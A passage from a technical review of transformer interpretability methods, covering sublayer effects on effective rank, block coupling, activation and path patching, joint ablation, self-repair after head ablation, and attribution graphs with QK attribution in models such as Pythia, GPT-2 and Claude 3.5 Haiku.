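The two sublayers also had opposite effects on the ratio of similarity between answer options to similarity within them. Attention lowered it by 4.0% and the MLP raised it by 2.5%.

The researchers chose the layer where effective rank is lowest, so it is not surprising that the two changes in rank nearly balance. At the bottom of a smooth curve, a layer changes the rank very little overall, so if one sublayer raises it, the other must lower it by about as much. The more informative finding is that attention consistently raises the rank and the MLP lowers it. Measuring every layer would show whether this holds elsewhere.

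In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each block, so the MLP can't be compressing what attention has just added. The opposite signs therefore don't depend on attention affecting the MLP in the same layer, though earlier attention outputs could still have an effect. The study measured the stream after adding attention's output and then after adding the MLP's, but this order is arbitrary in a parallel block. Because effective rank isn't additive, adding the MLP's output first would give somewhat different numbers for each.

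A spike could also affect the result. If one token's vector is far longer than the rest, nearly all the variance lies in one direction and the effective rank is close to 1. In Qwen2.5-7B the minimum comes about 11% of the way through the model, and spikes in other models also appear early. The study recomputed its maps after scaling all tokens to the same length and still found a minimum inside the model in 91% of cases, compared with more than 99.9% without the scaling. But it scaled the tokens after subtracting their average, which already contains the spike, so the scaling removes only part of the spike's influence. Recomputing the sublayer changes without the spike token would be a simple check.

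### Layers that respond to the same directions

*Transformer block coupling* is the name that Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, gave to a similarity between the ways different layers respond to their inputs. They studied more than 30 models and used the Jacobian of each layer without the skip connection, so it describes only what the layer adds. Singular value decomposition splits this Jacobian into

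$$J = USV^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, ordered by how strongly the layer responds to them. The columns of $U$ are the directions in which it writes its response, and $S$ holds the strengths. To compare layer $l$ with layer $l'$, Aubry and colleagues took the top $K$ directions of $l'$ and computed

$$A = U_{l',K}^\top\, J_l\, V_{l',K},\qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - S_{l,K}\rVert}{\sum_{k\le K} s_{l,k}},$$

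where $s_{l,k}$ are the top strengths of layer $l$. If both layers respond to the same inputs by writing in the same directions, $A$ equals $S_{l,K}$ and the coupling is 1.

For example, suppose $K=1$ and layer $l'$ responds to (1, 0) by writing along (0, 1). If layer $l$ responds to (1, 0) by writing (0, 2), then $A$ and the top strength of $l$ are both 2, so the coupling is 1. If layer $l$ writes (2, 0) instead, $A$ and the coupling are both 0. If layer $l$ writes (0, −2), $A$ is −2 and the coupling is −1.

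Aubry and colleagues found strong coupling between layers in trained models and none between different layers of untrained ones. They also found coupling between the Jacobians of different tokens. In the two largest Pythia models, coupling increased steadily over training and became strongest between nearby layers. Models with more coupling also scored higher on a standard set of benchmarks, with an $R^2$ of 0.8 (a correlation of about 0.9). Scores were more strongly related to coupling than to parameter count, number of layers or the width of the residual stream.

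Coupling and performance both increase with training, so a model trained longer or on better data could have more of both without coupling causing the better performance. In three small image models trained for the same study, coupling and accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the data points were snapshots from the same training runs, in which both quantities rise. The study's hypothesis is that coupling makes a token's path through the layers simpler, and that simpler computations generalise better. Testing this would require changing the amount of coupling while keeping the training the same.

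The measure also cannot distinguish cancellation from reinforcement. If two layers both respond to a direction $w$ by writing $-0.5w$, their top input and output directions match, so their coupling is 1. The coupling is also 1 if both write $+0.5w$. It is −1 only if one layer removes $w$ and the other adds to it. High coupling is therefore compatible with the finding that neighbouring layers oppose each other's outputs, because layers could be coupled by removing the same directions.

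The Jacobian covers the whole layer, which is the main limitation for studying attention and MLPs. Similarity between one layer and the next could come from their attention sublayers, from their MLPs, or only from the combination of the two. Computing separate Jacobians for the two sublayers would distinguish these cases.

### Where the studies agree and differ

The studies agree most closely that cancellation, opposed neurons, the minimum in effective rank and block coupling are all absent or very weak early in training, but the timing of these effects differs. Oh and colleagues found that the strongest neurons in each layer became opposed within the first few percent of training, while their scores were still at most a small fraction of their final size. Cancellation between OLMo 7B's layers appeared later, between 5% and 21% of the way through training. This order would make sense if neurons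 first acquire the right sign and then become strong enough to visibly affect whole layers, but the two results come from different models.

The results also broadly agree about depth. Cancellation between neighbours is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, outputs mostly oppose the stream in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, and neurons that reinforce their own input are more common in later layers. These boundaries don't coincide, but there is no strong reason to expect them to. A layer could reinforce the stream as a whole while removing part of the previous layer's output, so the cosine with the stream can turn positive before cancellation between neighbours weakens. The studies also used different texts, mostly maths problems for Csordás and colleagues and general text for Patrawala and colleagues.

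The studies differ more on how long an output lasts. Patrawala and colleagues describe an immediate correction, while Oh and colleagues found that a neuron's contribution kept about three fifths of its expected strength after four layers and about a fifth after twelve. These results are closer than they seem, because an average cosine of −0.2 also leaves most of each layer's output in place. The strongest removal in Llama may be limited to a few directions, in which case it would not show up in an average over all neurons.

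None of these results isolates the effect of an attention output on the MLP that reads it. Patrawala and colleagues didn't study Pythia or GPT-J, so they have no parallel-block baseline for the negative cosine between attention and the MLP in the same layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* includes a parallel model, but effective rank doesn't show whether the MLP removes the particular directions that attention added. Computing the cosine between the sublayers in Pythia would provide the baseline and take little compute.

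## How can one test whether one sublayer acts on the other?

A researcher can test whether a head acts on an MLP neuron by changing what the head writes and checking whether the neuron's contribution to the answer changes. Patrawala and colleagues similarly scaled one whole layer's output and measured what the next layer wrote. For individual components, the main tools are activation patching, path patching and joint ablation.

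Two small models show how the tests differ. In the linked model, a head adds 1 to the correct answer's logit and switches on a neuron that adds another 2. In the unlinked model, the head adds 3 and the neuron always adds 2, whatever the head does. The table shows how far the answer's logit falls under each test.

| Test | Linked model | Unlinked model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the head | 3 | 3 |
| Patch the neuron | 2 | 2 |
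| Patch the head only in the neuron's input | 2 | 0 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 |

### Patching a component or a single route

Activation patching replaces a component's output in a run on the normal prompt with its output from a contrasting prompt. Suppose that neither the head nor the neuron writes anything relevant on the contrasting prompt. In the linked model, patching the head lowers the logit by 3, because the neuron switches off too. Patching the head also lowers it by 3 in the unlinked model, and patching the neuron lowers it by 2 in both models. Patching one component at a time therefore shows that both matter, but not whether one acts through the other.

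Path patching changes only what the neuron receives. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can swap one term:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x - h + h',$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input before normalisation, $h$ is the head's output on the normal prompt and $h'$ is its output on the contrasting prompt. They compute what the neuron writes when it receives $x_{\text{patched}}$, then run the normal prompt again with only the neuron's output changed. Everything else still receives the head's normal output. The logit falls by 2 in the linked model and doesn't change in the unlinked one.

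In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used this kind of patching on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice questions. They distinguished a component's direct effect, which goes straight from its output to the logits, from its total effect, which also includes every route through later components. They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. One head in layer 24 stood out for its large total effect, most of which came from helping later heads find the right letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but suspected that later components might weaken a logit that is too high.

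Path patching can still miss a real link. It detects only information that differs between the two prompts. This is why Busigin and Pinter's attention patch closed 1% of the gap between "folder" and "food", even though the model needs attention to combine the pieces. If two heads each supply enough input to keep a neuron on, patching either route alone changes nothing. The patch also covers only the direct route to the neuron, so if the head acts through an MLP in between, the researcher has to patch that longer route as well.

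### Ablating two components together

Joint ablation removes the head and the neuron at once and compares the damage with the damage from removing each alone. If $L_h$, $L_n$ and $L_{hn}$ are the losses from ablating the head, the neuron and both, the interaction term is

$$I = L_{hn} - (L_h + L_n).$$

The losses here are falls in the right answer's logit, and normalisation is left out. Three wirings give three different results.

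| Wiring | Head ablated | Neuron ablated | Both ablated | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: the head switches on the neuron, which adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Independent: the head and the neuron each add 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup: the head adds 2, and the neuron adds 2 only if the head is silent | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |

The signs are easier to remember if we rearrange the formula:

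$$I = (L_{hn} - L_h) - L_n.$$

The part in brackets is the neuron's importance when the head is removed, and $L_n$ is its importance when the head is working. Removing the head lowers the neuron's importance from 2 to 0 in the chain and raises it from 0 to 2 in the backup wiring.

A negative term therefore need not mean that the components are redundant. In the chain, neither component can replace the other, and the model loses the answer if either one fails. The term is negative because the two separate losses overlap, so their sum counts some of the damage twice. Components that can replace each other give a positive term.

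A negative term also doesn't show that the head acts on the neuron. In the toy layer, ablating either head or both gave a loss of 2, as in the chain, but neither head read what the other wrote. They fed the same neuron, which needed both. A head and an early neuron could feed a later component in the same way. Path patching from the head to the early neuron would give 2 in a chain and 0 in this case, so it can distinguish the two cases when joint ablation can't.

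The term also depends on how one measures the loss. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) computed the effect of a joint intervention minus the sum of the separate effects for pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small. The difference was nonzero for many pairs. Their measure of gender bias was the factor by which an intervention changes a ratio of two probabilities, minus 1. Suppose two unrelated components each double this ratio. Each scores 1 alone, but together they multiply the ratio by 4 and score 3, so the difference is +1. On a logarithmic scale the two effects would add, and the difference would be zero. Some of the interactions they found may therefore come from the measure rather than the model.

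### Heads and neurons in medical models

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, jointly ablated heads and MLP neurons in six language models with extra training in medicine. They first looked for neurons that the models relied on to answer the medical exam questions in MedQA. For each candidate, they set all its output weights to their average size, keeping the signs, and measured how far the right option's lead over the strongest wrong option fell. They found 64 such neurons in AlphaMed-8B, a Llama-based model trained with reinforcement learning. Setting all 64 to their average activations cut accuracy on MedQA from 71.3% to 42.9%.

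In the joint test on AlphaMed-8B, ablating the heads gave a loss of 5.557, ablating the neurons gave 2.071, and ablating both gave 5.822. The interaction term is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, or 5.822 − 7.628 = −1.806. Shreyas and colleagues interpret this as redundancy between the heads and the neurons. They don't interpret the terms for the other five models, which lie between −0.36 and +0.25.

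A chain, in which one component feeds the other, fits the results at least as well. Ablating the neurons causes a loss of 2.071 when the heads are working, but only 0.265 more when the heads are already ablated, about 87% less. We would expect this drop if the heads supplied most of the neurons' input, but also if the neurons supplied the heads' input, or if both fed a later component that needs them together. If the heads and neurons could replace each other, the loss from ablating both should have been larger than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone.

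The evidence for any of these interpretations is weak. Shreyas and colleagues made one measurement per model, so they can't estimate the variance, and they describe the AlphaMed-8B result as unreplicated. They also describe the test without specifying which heads they ablated. Path patching from those heads to the 64 neurons would show whether the heads affect them, and repeating the joint ablation with 64 random neurons would show how large a term to expect by chance.

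### Searching for heads and MLPs at the same time

Shreyas and colleagues chose the neurons before testing them together with heads. Searching for the best combination of heads and neurons from the start means handling far more neurons than heads. Yan and colleagues gave each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal output to replace with its output on a contrasting prompt. They adjusted all these numbers at once by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them toward 0 or 1 and keeps the selected set small.

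This kind of search can find combinations that ranking components one by one would miss. In GPT-2 Medium, Yan and colleagues looked for the 40% of heads with the largest joint effect on gender bias in a set of sentences about occupations. The heads with the largest individual effects scored 0.205 together. Adding heads one at a time, each chosen for its contribution to the set so far, gave 0.237, but the whole sequence took 357 minutes. The gradient search reached 0.233 in under two minutes. In Llama 3.2 1B, the individually strongest 10% of heads scored 0.450 and the strongest 40% scored only 0.366, so the extra heads reduced the joint effect.

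When Yan and colleagues pooled heads and MLP neurons, the search selected almost only neurons, even when it could choose very few components. By their count, GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads and 24,576 neurons, and the neurons also have a much stronger combined effect. They count each of the 1,024 coordinates of a layer's MLP output as a neuron. Counting hidden units instead would give four times as many neurons and probably worsen the imbalance.

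They fixed this by treating each layer's MLP as one component, which gives GPT-2 Medium 24 MLP components alongside its 384 heads. They applied the grouped search to LLaMA-13B on a task that requires tracking the values of variables, and set it to find ten components. It returned eight heads, in layers 11 to 21, and the MLPs of layers 5 and 6.

Grouping makes the comparison possible, but it loses information about which neurons in a selected MLP matter. An MLP may also be selected because it combines many small effects, all unrelated to the selected heads. The two MLPs come before all eight heads, so they could affect what those heads copy or where they attend, but the heads could not affect the MLPs. Yan and colleagues didn't test the routes between them.

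### A choice between now and later

The order of components matters in the same way in a study by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They studied how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Using prompts that state different time horizons, they patched one attention or MLP sublayer at a time across 71 pairs of prompts and measured how much each patch changed the model's choice.

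Patching had clearly larger effects in four sublayers than in the rest: attention in layer 24, the MLPs in layers 35 and 31, and attention in layer 21. Estimating these effects from gradients, which takes less compute, also singled out layer 24 and layers 31 to 35. In the tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, the vectors for "sooner" and "later" choices overlapped heavily at first and then separated cleanly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to attention, which they think turns a graded representation of the time horizon into a choice between two options.

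These results suggest that the late MLPs reinforce a decision that attention writes in layer 24, but patching each sublayer separately can't confirm it. The MLP in layer 31 would rank just as high if it computed a preference from the time horizon without using layer 24's output. The ranking by size also doesn't show whether an MLP acts with the attention output or against it. One could test this by replacing the layer 24 attention output only in the input to the two MLPs. Their contribution to the chosen option should shrink if they reinforce the decision and rise if they oppose it.

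### The Hydra effect

Late MLPs do lower the logit of the predicted token in another model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected that ablating a sublayer would lower the logit of the model's top answer by at least the sublayer's direct effect on that logit, since ablation also removes input to later layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each sublayer, they computed the direct effect, then replaced the sublayer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less than the direct effect.

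To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later sublayer after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating an attention sublayer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The compensation came mostly from later attention sublayers after ablations in earlier layers, but almost entirely from the MLPs after an ablation in layer 23 of 32. At layer 23, a straight line relating the compensation to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

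In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-2 Small while studying how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. When they ablated the heads that usually copy that name, backup heads copied it instead. They suggested dropout as the cause, since it trains a model to cope with missing values. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

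### Backup and erasure

A new head taking over and an MLP subtracting less both reduce the damage from an ablation, but by different mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the second with an early component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If $x = 1$, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. They call the missing subtraction "anti-erasure".

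Here ablating the later component alone raises the logit by 0.7, which is a loss of −0.7, and ablating both costs 0.3. The interaction term is

$$0.3 - (0.3 - 0.7) = +0.7.$$

The term is positive, as it is for a backup, although no other component has taken over the missing one's work. Ablating one component at a time distinguishes the two cases, because removing a dormant backup leaves the answer unchanged, while removing a component that erases the answer improves it.

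If an MLP partly cancels a head's output, ablating the head also removes some of that cancellation, so the model seems to repair itself. The opposed neurons that Oh and colleagues found in trained models could produce this effect without any mechanism that detects damage.

Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair for a single head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a helpful head means that later components got worse without it, as in the chain.

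"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measures how later components compensate when an attention head is ablated, using ordinary text rather than a single task. The main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. The test was then repeated in other models. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the model could recover almost fully on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

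Individual neurons did much of the repair. For one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of that effect on over 40% of those tokens. Such a neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the MLP as a whole raised that logit. Different neurons helped on different tokens. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed a little, with effects that partly cancelled out, so a few neurons would not account for the whole response.

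### Repair by normalisation

Some of this repair involves no other component at all. In Pythia's parallel blocks, neither attention nor an MLP comes after a head in the last layer, yet Rushing and Nanda found self-repair there too. The only thing left to cause it is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. If ablating a head changes this number to $S'$, the logit changes by

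$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then scales up everything that remains by $S/S'$, the ratio of the normalisation scales before and after removal. Suppose the token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 − 10 = −0.31, so the 2% change in length offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

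How often ablating a head shortens the residual stream depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The stream got shorter in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zero. Zero-ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the right token's logit.

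They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, after capping the share on each token between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they say that normalisation explains at most 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect matters rather than as a precise measurement.

Normalisation can also create an interaction term between components that don't act on each other. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3), the first coordinate measures support for the right answer, and the logit is 10 times that coordinate divided by the vector's length. A head and a neuron each supply 1 of the 4. The intact logit is 8. Removing either component lowers it by 0.93, but removing both lowers it by 2.45, which exceeds the sum of the separate drops by about 0.60. A researcher could mistake this interaction term of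 +0.60 for one component weakly backing up the other. Holding the normalisation factor at its original value would make the term zero.

### Why would a model repair itself?

A model never loses a head in normal use, so it is surprising that training would produce backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda favour a simpler account, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces the remaining error. Under this hypothesis, if an earlier head has already copied the right name, there is no error left for a later head to reduce. If the earlier head has not copied it, the signal that a name is needed remains, and the later head responds to it.

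As evidence, they added a head's own output to its input and found that some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. This is what we would expect if a head stops once its task is complete. But they saw little sign of self-repair for induction heads and previous-token heads, and some known circuits depend on several specialised steps that other layers don't repeat. The hypothesis probably applies only to some heads.

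*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises a broader doubt about what self-repair is, because researchers found all the known compensating components in the same way, by ablating something and then looking for what changed. It treats the different kinds of ablation as different doses of one component. Zero ablation and mean ablation change the dose by an amount that varies with the prompt, while substituting output from another prompt should set it to that prompt's level. In the erasure example, the later component subtracts 0.7 for every unit the earlier one writes, at every dose, so the apparent repair is an ordinary response to a smaller input. Varying the dose gradually, as Patrawala and colleagues did with whole layers, would help distinguish a steady response like this from a backup that stays off until its input disappears.

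### How self-repair distorts ablation results

Ablating one component understates its contribution when other components compensate for its loss. A head with a direct effect of 1 and 70% compensation looks less important than a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and no compensation. Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm when the goal is only to find which components belong to a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still rank highest. It does more harm near the cutoff, where uneven compensation can cause a component to be wrongly included or excluded.

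Backups are harder to find than the components they replace because ablating a dormant backup in the intact model doesn't hurt performance, just like ablating an irrelevant component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ablates a main set of components, then ranks the others by how much more their ablation hurts performance than it did in the intact model. This increase is the interaction term, so the method looks for large positive terms. On the name-completion task, it recovered the backup heads already known in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports that the method works in eight other models from six families. The method applies to anything that adds to the residual stream, so it could in principle find MLPs that back up heads.

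The response also depends on how much one ablates. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more retrieval heads were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew. The copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that other heads have copied, weakened until their suppression had almost vanished by the tenth removal. A pairwise test would have captured only the start of these changes.

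*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also compared full ablation of the retrieval heads with cutting only their direct route to selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after full ablation, but about the same or slightly less after the cut. So they don't respond simply to losing the retrieval heads' output from their input, and the signal must reach them some other way, perhaps through components in between. The cut did raise the copy-suppression heads' contribution to the answer. Path patching along the direct route would therefore have detected the effect on the copy-suppression heads but missed the backup.

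Self-repair may also be why silencing heads had so little effect in Neo and colleagues' tests of next-token neurons. Measuring the neuron's activation as well as the final prediction can limit this problem, because later layers can keep a change in the neuron from affecting the output but can't reverse the change itself. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or patching single routes instead of whole components, all of which keep the model closer to the conditions it was trained under.

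## Can both sublayers be traced in one circuit?

Patching and ablation test a few chosen components at a time, whereas an attribution graph covers a whole computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each token, and its edges measure how much each feature contributes to later ones. The standard graph breaks the MLPs' computation into features but holds the attention patterns fixed. Tracing both sublayers in one circuit also requires explaining why each head attends where it does.

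### Attribution graphs built on transcoders

Most of these graphs rely on a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the output of their own layer's MLP and of every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only roughly approximates the original. Barez and colleagues report that the two models' top predictions match on only about half of prompts from the Pile.

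To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. At each layer and token they also add an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation of it. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on that prompt.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains why the freezing is useful. The softmax and the normalisation are the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next, so fixing them makes every effect between features linear. The heads' OV circuits stay in place, so heads still copy information between tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

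$$\text{edge}_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the vector it writes, $e_t$ contains the target's input weights, and $J$ is the linear map between $d_s$ and $e_t$. $J$ sums every route through the frozen heads and the residual stream.

In the toy layer, the neuron has activation 1 and writes (2, 0, 0). A later head gives the neuron's token an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the first coordinate. If a target feature reads that coordinate with a weight of 1, the edge from the neuron to the feature is 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. Silencing the neuron reduced the head's output by the same amount, from 1.5 to 0.5.

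The method fails for the toy layer's other head, which attends to P and Q. The neuron changes that head's query, which raises the head's attention to P from 27% to 73%. If the head copies a value of 1 from P and 0 from Q, it outputs 0.73 with the neuron on and 0.27 with it off, so the neuron is responsible for 0.46 of the result. But the frozen graph has an edge of 0.73 from P and no edge from the neuron.

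The graph therefore omits one of the three routes between the sublayers, in which an MLP changes where a later head attends. It also adds all heads together, so it doesn't show which heads contributed to an edge. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's work to fill both gaps. They acknowledge that the missing information made their earlier graphs useless for many prompts.

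### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Their method, QK attribution, applies to the attention score before the softmax. Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which lets them write the vectors at the query and key positions, $x_q$ and $x_k$, as sums of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\; f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error},$$

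where $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit, $a_i$ and $f_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the query position, and $a'_j$ and $f_j$ are those of feature $j$ at the key position. The terms add up exactly to the score. With 50 active features on each side there are 2,500 feature pairs, which researchers sort by size and read from the top.

Attention scores often depend on several pairs of query and key features at once. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after Mary" features in the key, and that "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the query independently interact with the same kind of feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute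 little to the score.

Suppose the "Mary" and "token after Mary" features each have activation 2 and a QK weight of 0.5 between them, while the two "aunt or uncle" features each have activation 1 and a weight of 1 between them. The score is 2 × 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, and it would fall to 1 if "Sue" did not follow "Mary". In the real model, the bias also matters because it interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains.

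The expansion is less complete for models with rotary position encoding. These models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the attention score depends partly on information that isn't in the residual stream.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, which is difficult because information can pass through several heads between two transcoder features. At each attention sublayer in between, it can go through any one of the $H$ heads or skip them all, so $L$ sublayers give $(H+1)^L$ routes, even without counting the different tokens a route might pass through. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, five sublayers give 371,293 routes. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

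Kamath and colleagues avoid it by making sure that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. They tried three ways to do this:

- Multi-token transcoders replace attention layers with features that each move between tokens through a fixed combination of heads.
- Sparse autoencoders on each attention layer's output add a node wherever a head writes, which breaks a chain of heads into single steps.
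- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer allow edges only between neighbouring layers.

They chose the last option because errors build up across layers in the other two, until error terms dominate the graph. An edge between features in neighbouring layers is then the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The attention part is

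$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h v_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the two features, $O_h V_h$ is head $h$'s OV circuit, and $A_h(p_s,p_t)$ is its attention weight between the source and target tokens. Each term is one head's "loading" on the edge. For example, suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a copying strength of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4, while a head with a strength of 1 and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.6. The first head carries 80% of the edge, so its attention score is the one to expand.

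This split puts both sublayers in the same graph. If a QK attribution shows that a feature drew a head's attention, the edges into that feature show whether it came from a head or an MLP in the previous layer.

### Aunt Sally

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the frozen graph, a strong edge runs directly from the "Sally" features at the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. So the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to that token rather than another.

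Kamath and colleagues found an earlier step at the first "Sally". A small group of heads moves information from "Aunt" to "Sally", turning an "Aunt" feature into a "the last token was Aunt" feature. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. A textbook previous-token head attends one position back whatever the tokens are, but these heads also seem to respond to the tokens themselves. The analysis leaves out positional information, so it doesn't show how much position and token content each contribute.

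At the second "Aunt", another small group of heads carries "Sally" forward. Their attention scores combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention score calculation of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. This left the information available for copying unchanged. As they reduced the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

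This is good evidence that the features affect the answer through the attention pattern, because the intervention directly changes only that pattern. It is less clear which heads are responsible. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because of self-repair, in which later heads start to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

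### Heads that check an answer

A frozen graph can look almost the same for two prompts with opposite answers. Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and differences between these inputs don't explain the outcome. The two cases differ in the attention heads that carry the inputs, which are "concordance heads" for yellow and "discordance heads" for red.

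QK attributions explain this difference. In concordance heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key together raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In discordance heads, both effects reverse. When Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No".

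The same heads behave similarly when the model checks whether 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. Instead, a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the "5". When GPT-J has to produce a sum, its MLPs compute a representation of it, so checking an answer may split the work between attention and MLPs differently from producing one.

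In the banana example, the QK weights of these heads link "banana" with "yellow". Attention may store this fact, or an earlier MLP may have already added the colour to the "banana" features, in which case the heads would only compare two colours. Tracing the MLP parts of the edges into the "banana" features could help distinguish these explanations.

### What the method gives up

The main drawback of using residual-stream features is that steps through MLPs are no longer linear. In a transcoder graph, the transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step. With residual-stream features, the researcher has to use the gradient of the real MLP, which describes only small changes around the current input. For example, some SwiGLU neurons nearly square their input. Given an input of 3, such a neuron outputs about 9 and has a gradient of about 6, so multiplying gradient by input credits the input with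 about 18, twice the actual output. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or apply only to one prompt.

QK attributions also explain scores rather than attention weights. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other token has a score of 1, so "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 5, "Sally" gets 12%, although every term in its own score is unchanged. An attention deactivation neuron reduces attention to other tokens in this way, by raising the score of the first token. The method can also expand the scores of competing tokens, but a researcher has to look through them by hand.

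Error terms can also prevent a full trace. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the correct option because of a "correct answer" feature on its tokens. They could not fully trace how the model computes that feature, because error terms hid what other tokens contributed.

### Replacing attention as well as the MLP

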